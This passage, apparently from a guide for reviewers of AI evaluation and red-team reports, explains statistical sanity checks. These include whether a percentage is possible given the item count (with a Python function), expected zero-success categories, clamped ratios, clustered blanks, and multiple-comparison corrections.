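Miller's paper contains rates that fail this check, in an invented example. He gives a fictional model a score of 83.6% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but 137 correct answers would be 83.5% and 138 would be 84.1%. The second model's score is 87.7% in one table and 86.7% in another, and neither matches a whole number of correct answers out of 164. The stated difference of 3.1 points fits only the second figure. His argument doesn't depend on these numbers, and averaging several answers per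 problem can produce rates in between. In a real report, rates like these would be a reason to ask for the counts.

A short function does the check:

```python
def possible(percent, n, decimals=1):
    margin = 0.5 * 10**-decimals + 1e-9
    return any(abs(100 * k / n - percent) <= margin
               for k in range(n + 1))

print(possible(83.6, 164))               # False
print(possible(3.0, 200))                # True
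print(possible(3.75, 200, decimals=2))   # False
print(possible(3.75, 160, decimals=2))   # True
```

The check catches most typing errors when there are 164 items, because only 165 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0% to 100.0% are possible. It cannot catch any once there are 1,000 trials or more, because all 1,001 percentages are then possible.

A reviewer can judge whether a report has too many categories with zero successes by estimating how many to expect. Suppose the report covers 20 categories of harm with 50 trials each, and the average success rate is 5%. If the true rate were the same in every category, each would have an 8% chance of no successes ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$), so one or two zeros would be normal. Twelve would be suspicious, although attacks may work on some categories and not on others. The reviewer should ask how many trials in those twelve categories were confirmed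 failures.

The absence of high ratios can be stronger evidence. Suppose a report gives 20 retention ratios, none above 1, and each has the standard error of 0.33 on the log scale from the earlier example. If the true ratios were all 1, about half of the reported ratios should be above 1. Even if the typical true ratio were 0.89, the chance that none would be above 1 is only about 1 in 8,000, assuming independent errors. If several ratios were exactly 1.00, clamping would be the obvious explanation.

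If the example's 40 blanks were equally likely in both conditions and independent of each other, the chance of all 40 occurring in the same condition would be about 2 in a trillion. A server failure during the second run could produce this pattern as easily as the safeguard could, so the reviewer should ask for the dates and error codes.

A reviewer can check a highlighted result by multiplying its p-value by the number of cells in the grid. For a p-value of 0.01 in a grid of 60 cells, this gives 0.6, so chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 results at least that extreme. If the team can't say how many cells it examined, the result is a reason to run new trials but not yet a finding.
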